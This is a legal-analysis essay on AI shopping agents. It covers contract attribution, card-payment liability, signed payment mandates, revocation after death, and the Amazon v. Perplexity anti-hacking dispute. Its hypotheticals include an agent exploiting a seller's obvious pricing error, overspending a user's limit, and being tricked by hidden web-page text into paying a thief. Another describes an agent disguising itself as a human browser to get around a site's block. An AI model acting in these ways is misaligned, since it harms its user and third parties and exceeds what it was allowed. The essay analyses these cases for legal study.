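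The majority's approach is also difficult to apply to an AI agent. Someone at B2C2 had typed in the price of 10 bitcoin, and a court could ask him why. When a language model decides what to offer for gloves, there may be no person who chose the price. A judge could look at the provider's standing instructions or the user's request, but they might not mention price.

Unlike B2C2's program, an AI agent may also be able to notice the other side's error. Suppose it finds a $2,000 ultrasound probe on sale for $20, records in its log that the price is probably a typing error, and buys ten. A human buyer who knew this might be unable to enforce the sale. In the Singapore case about underpriced laser printers, the shop refused to deliver, and the buyers lost in court because they had known the price was a mistake. If a human assistant had placed the order, agency law could treat her knowledge as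 her employer's, a rule that DeMott calls imputation. Software is not a legal agent, so that rule does not apply directly. On the majority's approach, using software might therefore let Dr Ruiz keep a bargain that she could not have kept if she had bought the probes herself, which is a good reason to prefer Mance's test for AI agents.

### The UN's model law and India's statutes

In July 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries may choose to enact. The official guide published with the text explains that the Model Law covers AI (UNCITRAL, 2025). Unlike UETA, the Model Law expressly includes systems that work in a "non-deterministic manner", meaning that the same input can produce different outputs.

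Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. If they have not agreed on one, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide lists factors that can help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. This is clearer than UETA's reference to the person operating or programming the machine, and the guide expressly allows for systems that third parties run. Article 7 also provides that an unexpected outcome is not, by itself, a reason to deny attribution.

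The order for 1,000 boxes is therefore still Dr Ruiz's under Article 7. Article 8, which countries may leave out, could nevertheless stop the supplier from relying on it. She would have to show two things:

- She could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The supplier knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that she did not expect it.

An order for 100,000 boxes probably meets both conditions. An order for 1,000 probably doesn't if the supplier has never dealt with her, because nothing about it looks wrong. The first condition could become harder to meet as people learn more about AI agents' mistakes, because a supplier might argue that everyone knows the agents sometimes get quantities wrong. She could answer that the test concerns this particular order, and the guide does tie the assessment to the particular action and its circumstances.

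Article 8 applies even if the software worked as its makers designed it, so Dr Ruiz would not have to prove a malfunction. Whether it applies also depends on what the supplier ought to have known, a test closer to Mance's approach than to the majority's in *Quoine*. The drafters considered a general rule on a party's state of mind when it uses software. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation. The drafters left the matter to judges because countries' existing rules vary so much.

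The Model Law binds nobody until a country enacts it, but such texts can be widely adopted. By 2024, more than 90 countries had enacted the Model Law's 1996 predecessor on electronic commerce. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes another model law, meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including the one on automated contracting.

India's Information Technology Act 2000 is already in force, though it was not written for AI agents. Section 10A protects contracts that people make electronically. Section 11 attributes a message to a person if it came from a system that she, or someone on her behalf, programmed to operate automatically. This fits a stock-control program well, but it is less clear that a provider who builds one AI agent for millions of customers has programmed it on behalf of each of them.

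*Law Of Agency And AI Agent* (Patel, 2026) applies the Indian Contract Act of 1872 to the example of an AI agent that spends ₹200,000 when its user has set a limit of ₹50,000. Under sections 227 and 228, a principal is bound only by the part of a deal that she authorized, if it can be separated from the rest. If it can't, she is not bound at all. In the Act's own example, an agent told to buy 500 sheep buys 500 sheep and 200 lambs for a single price, and the principal may reject the whole purchase.

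A court could perhaps hold Dr Ruiz to 100 boxes if the invoice charged $8 a box, but a single price for the whole shipment might release her entirely. Patel accepts, however, that Indian law does not recognize software as an agent, so these sections apply only by analogy. Section 237 of the same Act also recognizes apparent authority, which could help the seller.

### Old rules and open-ended software

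UETA's drafters assumed that a program could act only within its preset programming, but thought that software might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", for example by learning from experience and writing new instructions for itself. If that happened, they wrote, courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

The definition still fits, since an AI agent that finds a supplier and places an order is plainly a program that starts transactions without review by an individual. The comment that intention comes from "the programing and use of the machine" is a less good description of such agents.

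Someone who programs a computer to order 100 boxes whenever stock falls below 50 has, in a sense, agreed to each order in advance. Dr Ruiz told her AI agent only to keep the clinic running and look after her money. The agent might order gloves, but it might also sign a three-year lease on an ultrasound machine for $900 a month, or $32,400 in total, and it is much less natural to say that she intended the lease.

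One answer is that contract law depends on how people's conduct appears to others, not on their private intentions. The leasing company received an acceptance in her name from software she had set to work. TinyFish's *The Load-Bearing Word* reports that the American legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin build on this principle in their work on AI, and calls their position the hardest line on who should bear the risk.

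This deals fairly well with whether a contract exists, but less well with mistake. A mistake is a false belief, and Dr Ruiz had no belief about the lease, because she didn't know about it. She could say she wrongly believed her AI agent would make only routine purchases, but that is a belief about how her software would behave. The majority in *Quoine* did not regard the buyers' similar belief about the exchange as a mistake about the terms.

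People saw this problem coming. According to TinyFish, a working group's memorandum of 1999 to UETA's drafters proposed treating a program's operations as the user's acts, but with defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". The final statute contains no such list, although parts of the idea survive elsewhere in the text and comments:

| Defence in the 1999 memorandum | What UETA provides |
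|---|---|
| Lack of authority | Section 9 leaves the existing law on attribution unchanged |
| Malfunction | Section 10 sends most system errors to the law of mistake |
| Hijacking | The comments on section 9 allow evidence of forgery and discuss claims that a hacker intervened |
| Unpredictable operation | No specific rule, only the comment inviting courts to reinterpret "electronic agent" |

Leaving out the last defence was probably right. Almost anything an AI agent does is unpredictable to some degree. If unpredictability were enough to cancel a contract, Dr Ruiz could order gloves at $8 a box, see the price fall to $6 a week later, and cancel by blaming her software. Sellers would have to treat every order from an AI agent as provisional. Article 8 of the Model Law is a better version of the same idea, because it also requires that the seller knew or ought to have known that the order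 was unexpected.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute concerns claims for harm, so it does not settle whether an order placed by an AI agent forms a contract.

### Chatbots and recent cases

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is often cited on who is responsible for an AI system's promises, although the customer did not win on the basis of a contract. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel.

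British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held that Air Canada had been careless about the accuracy of what it told customers. It found that Moffatt, a customer, had reasonably relied on the airline's chatbot and had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Because this was a claim for negligent misrepresentation, the tribunal did not have to decide whether the chatbot had made a binding offer. A customer who relies on a company's chatbot may therefore recover a loss even if the parties had no contract on the terms the chatbot described. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a company's software, not a customer's.

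American courts have since considered related questions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed against a company that supplies software for screening job applicants, on the theory that it was the employers' agent. This supports the view that a provider can be a legal agent even though its software cannot. In August 2026, a federal appeals court treated the AI agent as a tool in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. According to Patel, it concluded that the user, not the provider, was accessing Amazon's computers with the AI agent's help. That case is about access to websites, and neither decision holds a consumer to her AI agent's mistaken purchase.

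Frankfurt Kurnit wrote in June 2026 that the law had not settled when a consumer's own AI agent binds her. It is also unsettled when the agent binds her to the terms that come with a purchase. Suppose the supplier's site requires buyers to accept a 20% fee for returns, and Dr Ruiz's AI agent ticks the box. If she returns $7,200 worth of unwanted gloves, the fee under those terms is $1,440. UETA allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew of "the resulting terms and agreements", which favours the supplier. But American courts usually ask whether a customer had reasonable notice of online terms, and here the site showed them only to her software.

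## Paying with the user's money, and proving what the user allowed

Suppose Dr Ruiz tells her AI agent to buy a television for her home and spend at most $200, and it pays $900 with her card. Contract law determines what she owes the shop. Whether her bank must refund her is a separate matter, and in the United States it depends partly on which kind of card the agent used.

### If the agent used a debit card

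Regulation E, a federal rule under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit cards and other electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts. It limits what a customer can lose through an "unauthorized" payment. The regulator is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a payment is unauthorized if:

- a person other than the consumer started it
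- that person had no actual authority to do so
- the consumer received no benefit from it

But if the consumer gave that person her card, PIN or other means of access, the payment doesn't count as unauthorized unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, she is "fully liable" even when the person, such as a family member or co-worker, goes beyond what she allowed. So if Dr Ruiz lends her brother the card and tells him to spend no more than $200, but he spends $900, the bank owes her nothing.

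It is less clear how this applies to software. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), from a company that sells tools for handling payment disputes, found no CFPB guidance on AI agents as of November. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, so the AI agent itself is not one. That leaves two plausible readings:

1. The AI agent is Dr Ruiz's tool, so she started the payment herself.
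2. The provider, which is an organization, started the payment. She gave it the card, so it is in the same position as her brother.

She bears the $900 on both. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) describes liability between customer and bank as largely settled, but the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) says only that consumers "may be liable" for their agents' mistakes.

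The two readings give different results if Dr Ruiz tells the bank to refuse the agent's payments and the agent then pays again. The new payment is unauthorized if the provider counts as the person who made it. If the agent is only her tool, she has paid again herself and her warning achieved nothing. That would be absurd, which is a good reason to treat the provider as the person here, even though the tool view works well for contracts.

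Regulation E also requires banks to correct "incorrect" transfers. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks may unwittingly pay for AI agents' mistakes. This seems doubtful when the bank sent exactly the $900 specified in the order.

If a thief tricks Dr Ruiz into handing over her card details and uses them, the payment is unauthorized. It is less clear whether a payment is unauthorized if hidden text on a web page tricks her AI agent into paying the thief, an attack known as prompt injection. The thief never had her card, and it is debatable whether the thief or the agent started the payment.

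The rule may protect a careless customer better than a careful one. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) explains that a bank cannot increase a customer's liability because she was careless. Someone who writes her PIN on her card and loses it therefore keeps the legal limits on her liability, while someone who carefully chooses an AI agent, gives it the card and sets a budget may have no such limits.

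### If it used a credit card

Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, defines unauthorized use more narrowly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014) excludes use by anyone with "actual, implied, or apparent authority" from the definition. The cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use.

The $50 cap will rarely matter in a dispute about an AI agent. The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* repeats the rule about family members and co-workers, so a cardholder whose helper overspends is liable for everything until she notifies the card company. If someone with no authority orders online using only the card's details, she owes nothing. Because an AI agent shops online, Dr Ruiz will usually owe either the full price or nothing.

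Dr Ruiz has another option if she paid by credit card. Goodwin notes that Regulation Z lets consumers dispute a purchase if they did not accept the goods or the shop did not deliver them as agreed. Goodwin expects some people to claim one of these grounds when they merely dislike what their agent chose, and says that the shop bears the loss in practice when they succeed. But if the shop sent exactly the television that the agent ordered, Dr Ruiz's complaint is really about her software. She can also raise with the card company any claim she has against the shop, though the CFPB's comments make clear that this creates no new claims.

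The table compares the most that she could lose on a $900 television by law.

| What happened | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| She gave the agent the card and a $200 limit, and it spent $900 | $900 | $900, unless a dispute over the goods succeeds |
| A thief took the card to a shop, and she told the bank within two business days of learning of the theft | $50 | $50 |
| She knew of the theft but waited, and the thief bought the television on the third business day | $500 | $50 |
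| The agent spent $900 after she had told the bank to refuse its payments, and she returned the television | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |

A debit-card holder can lose more than $500 if she does not report the theft within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows the first unauthorized payment. Card networks such as Visa usually waive the customer's whole share of unauthorized payments, but the waiver doesn't cover a payment that the law treats as authorized. According to Chargeflow, Visa's rules of October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for any action by the company that provides her payment agent.

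Dr Ruiz's clinic has less protection. Regulation E covers only accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes. State law governs wire transfers and other commercial payment orders. Goodwin explains that if a bank follows an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, the customer generally has to accept the payment even if nobody authorized it. The $50 cap on credit cards also covers business cards.

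None of these rules decides whether the provider must repay Dr Ruiz. Goodwin considers this the greater legal risk, because courts will have to work out case by case what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

### The European approach

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, focuses more on how the payer approved the payment. For most online payments, a bank must check at least two of three things: something the payer knows, such as a password; something she has, such as her phone; and something she is, such as her fingerprint. The bank must also tie the approval to a specific amount and payee, so approval for €200 at one shop cannot be reused for €900 at another. If the bank skipped a required check and the payment was unauthorized, the payer bears no loss unless she acted fraudulently.

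This makes it harder for an AI agent to buy things while its user is asleep. She can authorize a seller to charge her card later, but if she did not approve an exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected, the Directive lets her ask for a refund within eight weeks. If Dr Ruiz were in Europe, she could at least argue that she could not reasonably have expected a €900 charge after setting a €200 limit.

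On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed rules specifically for shopping agents. Chargeflow reports that users would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some (for example, those above a certain price), or none. If an agent's provider is paid for suggesting a purchase, the agent would have to disclose this and get the user's confirmation, whatever setting they had chosen. The proposal is not yet law.

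### Limits the agent cannot ignore

Telling an AI agent to spend at most $200 helps only if it follows the instruction. A payment card with a $200 limit is safer, because the bank declines the $900 purchase even if the agent misunderstood. But if the limit applies only to each purchase, the agent could still spend $900 in five purchases of $180, so Dr Ruiz also needs a limit on the total.

Dr Ruiz can limit the agent's access to accounts in a similar way. She can give it an access token instead of her password. A token is a code that lets software do certain things in an account, usually for a limited time. One token might let the agent read the clinic's invoices but not pay them. If something goes wrong, she can cancel the token without changing her password.

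An ordinary token may not show who is using it or on whose behalf. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining a credential that identifies the user, another that identifies the AI agent, and a delegation token that records what the user has allowed the agent to do. A website could check all three before acting. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on similar problems, including how to link an AI agent's actions to the person who authorized them. The paper proposed building on existing identity standards.

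Another option is to require the user's approval for unusual purchases. The more often an agent asks, the less work it saves, and a user who gets twenty requests a day may stop reading them. Goodwin recommends a pause for unfamiliar shops, unusual amounts and new payment methods, which seems a sensible compromise.

### One purchase from mandate to receipt

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, combines several of these ideas. It uses "mandates", digitally signed records of what a user has approved. The signature shows which key signed a record and whether anyone has changed it since. Google has given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in.

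AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* covers purchases made both with the user present and without her. Suppose Dr Ruiz wants one of three television models for at most $200, and will be seeing patients when the price drops. The purchase would go like this:

1. Her AI agent drafts two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate lists the three models and the shops it may use. The payment mandate sets the $200 maximum and names her card.
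2. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen that runs on ordinary code and not on a language model, shows her the terms. She approves them with her fingerprint, and the mandates are signed.
3. The agent later finds one of the models for $189. The shop sends it a signed record of the item and the price.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this exact purchase, using a key that the open mandates name.
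5. Her digital wallet checks the payment mandate against her limits and releases a payment code for this purchase.
6. The shop checks the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks that the payment matches the order.
7. The shop and the processor each issue a signed receipt.

If the agent had tried to spend $900, the wallet should have refused at step 5.

These records would be useful in a dispute, but each proves something quite narrow.

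| Record | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | Which conditions were approved on the trusted surface | That they included everything Dr Ruiz cared about |
| Shop's signed checkout | What the shop offered and at what price | That the television is any good |
| Closed mandates | That the agent's key approved this purchase, and whether it met the conditions | Why the agent chose it, or whether someone had manipulated the agent |
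| Receipts | That the shop accepted the order and the processor accepted the payment | That the television arrived |
| Agent's activity log | What the software recorded while shopping | That the log is complete, if the provider alone controls it |

The first row will probably cause the most trouble. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight meeting every condition the user set, but leaves her one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. The mandate would show that the agent followed instructions. The user would reply that she obviously wanted a connection she could catch.

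It also matters whose key signed the open mandates. The protocol lets the user sign with her own credential or the provider sign after obtaining her approval. If the provider signs, the evidence that Dr Ruiz agreed comes from a company she may want to sue. The records can also count against her because, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, activity logs could help companies show that a user authorized the agent.

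AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every AI agent as a potential attacker. The conditions therefore limit the damage but don't guarantee a good purchase. A manipulated agent could still buy the worst of the three televisions, but the wallet should not let it spend more than $200.

### Taking the authority back

Dr Ruiz may change her mind. Under the rules set out by the American Law Institute, a principal can revoke a human agent's actual authority at any time, with a few exceptions, even after promising not to. The revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Apparent authority can last longer, until the other side can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has permission.

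By analogy, telling an AI agent to stop may not be enough. A supplier that has filled the agent's orders for months could reasonably keep filling them, so the user should tell the supplier too. She should also tell her bank and card company, because their rules generally leave her liable until she does.

A signed mandate could still work after the user has told the agent to stop, because the checks AP2 lists for shops and wallets cover signatures and conditions, not whether she has changed her mind. The protocol does recommend that shopping agents give users a way to manage active mandates, and that mandates last no longer than the task requires. Its sample mandates expire after an hour. That is long enough to buy a television, but a mandate for a year of monthly glove orders would have to last much longer.

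### If the user dies or loses capacity

Authority can also end without anyone revoking it. Suppose Dr Ruiz has a stroke and is unconscious for three weeks. A human agent's authority would continue until the agent had notice that her incapacity was permanent or that a court had declared her incapable. A durable power of attorney is a written document that can keep the authority in force even then. Ticking a box in an app is unlikely to meet the formal requirements for one, and the software could not be the agent it names. This is unfortunate, because someone in hospital may badly need help paying her bills.

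Death ends a human agent's authority, but again only when the agent has notice. Suppose that Dr Ruiz dies on Monday and that her AI agent keeps ordering $800 worth of gloves from her usual supplier. If the provider were her legal agent, the rules would probably work out like this:

- On Tuesday, neither the provider nor the supplier knows. The order binds her estate, which owes $800.
- On Wednesday, her brother tells the provider, but it fails to stop the software. On Thursday the agent orders again. The provider no longer has actual authority, but the supplier still doesn't know and can probably hold the estate to the order. The estate would have a good claim against the provider.
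- On Friday, her brother tells the supplier. An order on Saturday does not bind the estate.

The tool view has more difficulty with these orders, because it treats them as Dr Ruiz's own acts and she was dead when the agent placed them. A fixed monthly order is comparable to a vending machine sale made the morning after the machine's owner dies, which nobody would try to undo. The comparison works less well if the agent decides by itself, a week after her death, to sell her shares and buy others, because she made no decision about those trades.

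The agency rules give more sensible results, but they depend on notice, and it is unclear what would count as notice to software. Suppose her brother e-mails her friends about the funeral and the AI agent reads her inbox. A human assistant who read the message would know that she had died, but the AI agent might ignore it while looking for invoices. If the agent stopped whenever it read such a message, anyone could stop it by sending a false one.

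A better test would be what the provider knew or should have known. The provider can set up a way for relatives to report a death and can stop the software. An e-mail in the inbox should perhaps oblige the provider to have the agent pause and check, without being treated as proof. The Restatement offers some support for this, because a human agent's authority also ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer consent.

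Sometimes nobody will tell the provider that the user has died. Suppose Dr Ruiz had signed a mandate for $800 a month for a year and died after the second payment. The agent could have made ten more payments, totalling $8,000. If the mandate had expired every month unless she renewed it, the agent could have made at most one more.

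## When the user says yes and the website says no

Dr Ruiz may have given her AI agent clear instructions and a card with a sensible limit, but the shop may still not want the agent on its website. The leading American case on this is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity is an AI company whose web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Amazon customers used the Assistant in their own accounts, and Amazon told Perplexity to keep it out.

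### How the Assistant shops

Comet has three parts, as EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) explains. (EFF is a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court.) The browser runs on the user's computer, the Assistant works inside the browser, and Perplexity's AI systems run on its own servers. If Dr Ruiz asks the Assistant to buy gloves on Amazon, this happens:

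1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. Amazon recognizes her from a cookie that it set when she logged in.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from her computer to Perplexity's servers, along with her request.
3. The servers work out the next step, such as clicking on a particular box of gloves, and send back an instruction.
4. The Assistant carries out the step in the browser, which sends any resulting request to Amazon.

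The cycle repeats until the Assistant has placed the order. Amazon receives messages only from Dr Ruiz's computer, and her password stays on it. But Perplexity's servers direct the clicks and may receive images of pages that only she can open.

Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to keep to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). A browser normally identifies its software to each website with a short label called the user-agent string. Amazon alleged that Comet sent the label for Google's Chrome, so Amazon could not tell the Assistant from a human customer. HaystackID, an electronic evidence company, reports that Amazon approached Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025, sent a cease-and-desist letter on 31 October, and sued four days later. Perplexity responded with a blog post titled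 "Bullying Is Not Innovation".

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California statute. The CFAA creates crimes, but victims can also sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity:

- intentionally accessed a computer
- did so without authorization, or went beyond its authorization
- obtained information by doing so
- obtained it from a "protected computer"
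- caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year

### The district court required two permissions

Judge Maxine Chesney followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Power ran a website that gathered a person's social media accounts in one place. With its users' permission, it also sent messages promoting Power from their Facebook accounts, and it continued after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter.

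The Ninth Circuit held that Power needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users. The users controlled their data, but Facebook stored it on its servers. The judges compared Power to a man whose friend lends him the key to her safe-deposit box. If he brings a shotgun to the bank and the bank bans him, the key does not entitle him to return.

Chesney saw strong evidence that Perplexity had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Search Engine Journal. On 9 March 2026 she issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to destroy the Amazon data it had collected through Comet. The order never took effect, because Chesney delayed it for a week and the Ninth Circuit then put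 it on hold during the appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

If Perplexity was entering Amazon's computers, Chesney's conclusion is hard to fault, because *Power Ventures* bound her. The appeals court rejected that premise.

### The appeals court asked who had entered

On 4 August 2026 three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously cancelled the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out their reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

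1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and "whoever" means a person, which can include a company.
2. Accessing a computer means entering it, or entering some part of it.
3. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. Only the user's browser does.
4. Receiving screenshots from the user's computer and sending it instructions do not, by themselves, amount to entering Amazon's computers.
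5. The Assistant cannot be the one who enters, however advanced it is, because it is a tool and not a person.
6. So the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

The judges therefore did not have to decide whether Perplexity needed Amazon's permission. They distinguished *Power Ventures* because the earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had mostly analyzed authorization. The facts also differed, because Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). *Power Ventures* is still good law, but a website now has to prove that the provider accessed the site before it can rely on the rule about two permissions.

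The judges also used the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applied even though Amazon was suing for a civil remedy, because the CFAA's words must mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. If the Assistant's visits were hacking by Perplexity, a customer like Dr Ruiz, who asked it to buy gloves through her own account, might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the crime.

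Step 4 is the weakest. Step 5 rules out the Assistant, but a tool can have more than one user, and Perplexity's servers seem to be using this one too. If someone steers a camera drone into an office from a van outside, we would naturally say he has entered the office. Amazon similarly argued that Perplexity's servers directed a program that behaved like an efficient human shopper. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. The judges did not choose between these comparisons, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*.

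The result is easier to defend than step 4. Dr Ruiz starts each task, the account is hers, and the rule of lenity favours Perplexity if the question is close. The ruling on California's statute is less secure. That law defines access to include causing input to a computer, which Perplexity's instructions plausibly do to Amazon's computers, and it also covers a person who causes unauthorized access. But the judges held that the state claim failed with the federal one, because the user was the person accessing the site.

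They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. For example, Amazon complained that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product, and its expert could not fully reproduce the security risks Amazon alleged.

On 18 August Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider. It argued that the ruling had reduced website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", as MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026) reports. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August decision concerned only whether Amazon was likely to win, so the lawsuit went back to Chesney.

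### What Amazon can still do

A footnote in the opinion preserves Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon could close Dr Ruiz's account for using the Assistant, or sue her for breach of contract. It has a commercial reason not to, since she is a customer. Zefang Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, notes that the record contains no sign that Amazon has closed any account over use of the Assistant.

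Dr Ruiz would probably not violate the CFAA, the federal anti-hacking law, by breaking the terms. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the CFAA. The test, it said, was whether the gates to a computer, or to part of it, are up or down for that person. The gates were up for the sergeant, and they are up for Dr Ruiz while her login works. She would be at greater legal risk if Amazon closed her account and she had the agent use her brother's.

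If Amazon did sue Dr Ruiz, she might struggle to show what happened. HaystackID points out that the user may hold only part of the record, with the rest on the provider's servers. Dr Ruiz might need a subpoena to get the rest, and the provider might already have deleted it.

Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ, a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles, in a dispute over the CFAA. Later that year a district court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban (Ropes & Gray, 2026). To win a contract claim against Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity itself, and not just its users, had accepted Amazon's terms.

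Amazon could also sue for trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property, such as a computer. Pattison and colleagues describe two cases with opposite outcomes. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a court stopped a program that produced about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the court rejected Intel's claim against a man who had e-mailed tens of thousands of its employees, because he had not damaged or impaired its computers. One agent buying gloves is much closer to *Hamidi*. But platforms have told the researchers that an agent answering a single request may generate 20 times as much traffic as a human, and a million such agents could be a burden.

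Ticketmaster's 2007 win against RMG is also a precedent for holding the toolmaker responsible. RMG's software helped ticket brokers snap up scarce tickets, and Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, recalls that RMG also relayed its customers' requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. He wonders whether Amazon could win in a similar way.

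### If the agent worked differently

Suppose Dr Ruiz uses an agent that runs entirely on its provider's servers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, has worked on its own virtual computer since 2025. The provider's machine now contacts Amazon directly, so step 3 of the court's argument fails, and the case looks more like *Power Ventures*. Amazon's cease-and-desist letter could matter a great deal, even though Dr Ruiz has given the same instruction and bought the same gloves.

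Wu considers this an arbitrary place to draw the line and would instead ask whom the agent is acting for. Under this test, courts would presume that a provider has the same permission to enter the website as the user while its agent carries out her request. The website could defeat the presumption by showing that the provider used a particular visit for its own purposes, such as collecting data for an unrelated project.

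An earlier case gives Wu some support. Rimini Street, a support company, used automated tools to download Oracle's materials for customers who were entitled to them, although Oracle's terms banned the method. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit held that this did not violate California's computer statute.

Wu's test seems better than one that depends on where the software runs, but many errands will serve both the user and the provider. This happens when the provider earns a fee on each purchase, as Meta plans to with Muse. The test would probably still protect the provider if the user asked for the purchase. It would be harder to apply if the fee had influenced which shop the agent visited.

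Next, suppose that an agent on Dr Ruiz's own computer **acts while she is asleep**. If she has told it to order 100 boxes from Amazon every Sunday night, the access still seems to be hers because she chose the website and the task in advance, much as a timed e-mail is sent by the person who wrote it. This is less clear if she only told the agent to keep the clinic running and it chose Amazon itself, because the CFAA requires intentional access and she may not have known that the agent would go there. The Ninth Circuit stressed that the Assistant depended on the user's direction, and left open whether a provider could control an agent so closely that the provider itself accesses the website. The fewer decisions the user makes, the more plausible it is that the access is the provider's, even if every message comes from her computer.

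Finally, an agent may **hide that it is software**, as Amazon accused the Assistant of doing. The Ninth Circuit did not resolve this dispute, because a false label does not change who enters the site. Hiding it could still break Amazon's terms and might support a claim based on deception.

Concealment would matter more if the provider were the one entering. Amazon blocked the Assistant for a time, and Wu argues that getting around the block was not hacking, because the block targeted the customer's choice of software and not her right to enter. That is debatable, because a technical block looks more like a gate than a clause in the terms does. The Supreme Court left open in *Van Buren* whether limits in contracts and policies count as gates.

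### The website's property and the user's helper

Amazon has good reasons to want control. An agent in a customer's account can see her past orders and spend her money, and a malicious web page might manipulate it. If Dr Ruiz later says that she never ordered the gloves, Amazon needs to know whether she, her software or a thief placed the order. Amazon also built the site and pays to run it. Perplexity's Assistant competes with Amazon's own shopping assistant, and American competition law does not generally require a company to help its rivals.

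The main argument for the user is that she is already entitled to use the website. The *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) argues that a service acting at her request and with her consent "stands in the user's shoes". EFF warns that letting websites veto the software people use to visit them would also let them forbid password managers and the screen readers that blind people rely on. In 2020 Facebook threatened the developers of an alternative browser under anti-hacking laws because the browser changed how Facebook looked to users.

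Both groups object most strongly to the use of criminal law. Congress passed the CFAA in 1986 to deal with computer break-ins, and under Amazon's reading a company could make a customer's helper criminally liable by sending a letter. The ACLU also worries about research that depends on automated tools. It cites a survey of 167 researchers in which more than half feared that the social network X would sue them over their findings or data. Over 100 studies of X had stalled, changed direction or ended.

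EFF also makes a narrower argument: most of Amazon's pages are public, and the Ninth Circuit held in the hiQ case that a public page has no access barrier to bypass. This argument covers an agent that compares glove prices, but not one that buys the gloves, because it has to use Dr Ruiz's account.

The case against criminal liability is convincing, but it does not mean that a website must let agents in. Bringing a dog into a bakery that bans them is not burglary, but the bakery can still enforce its ban by asking the customer to leave.

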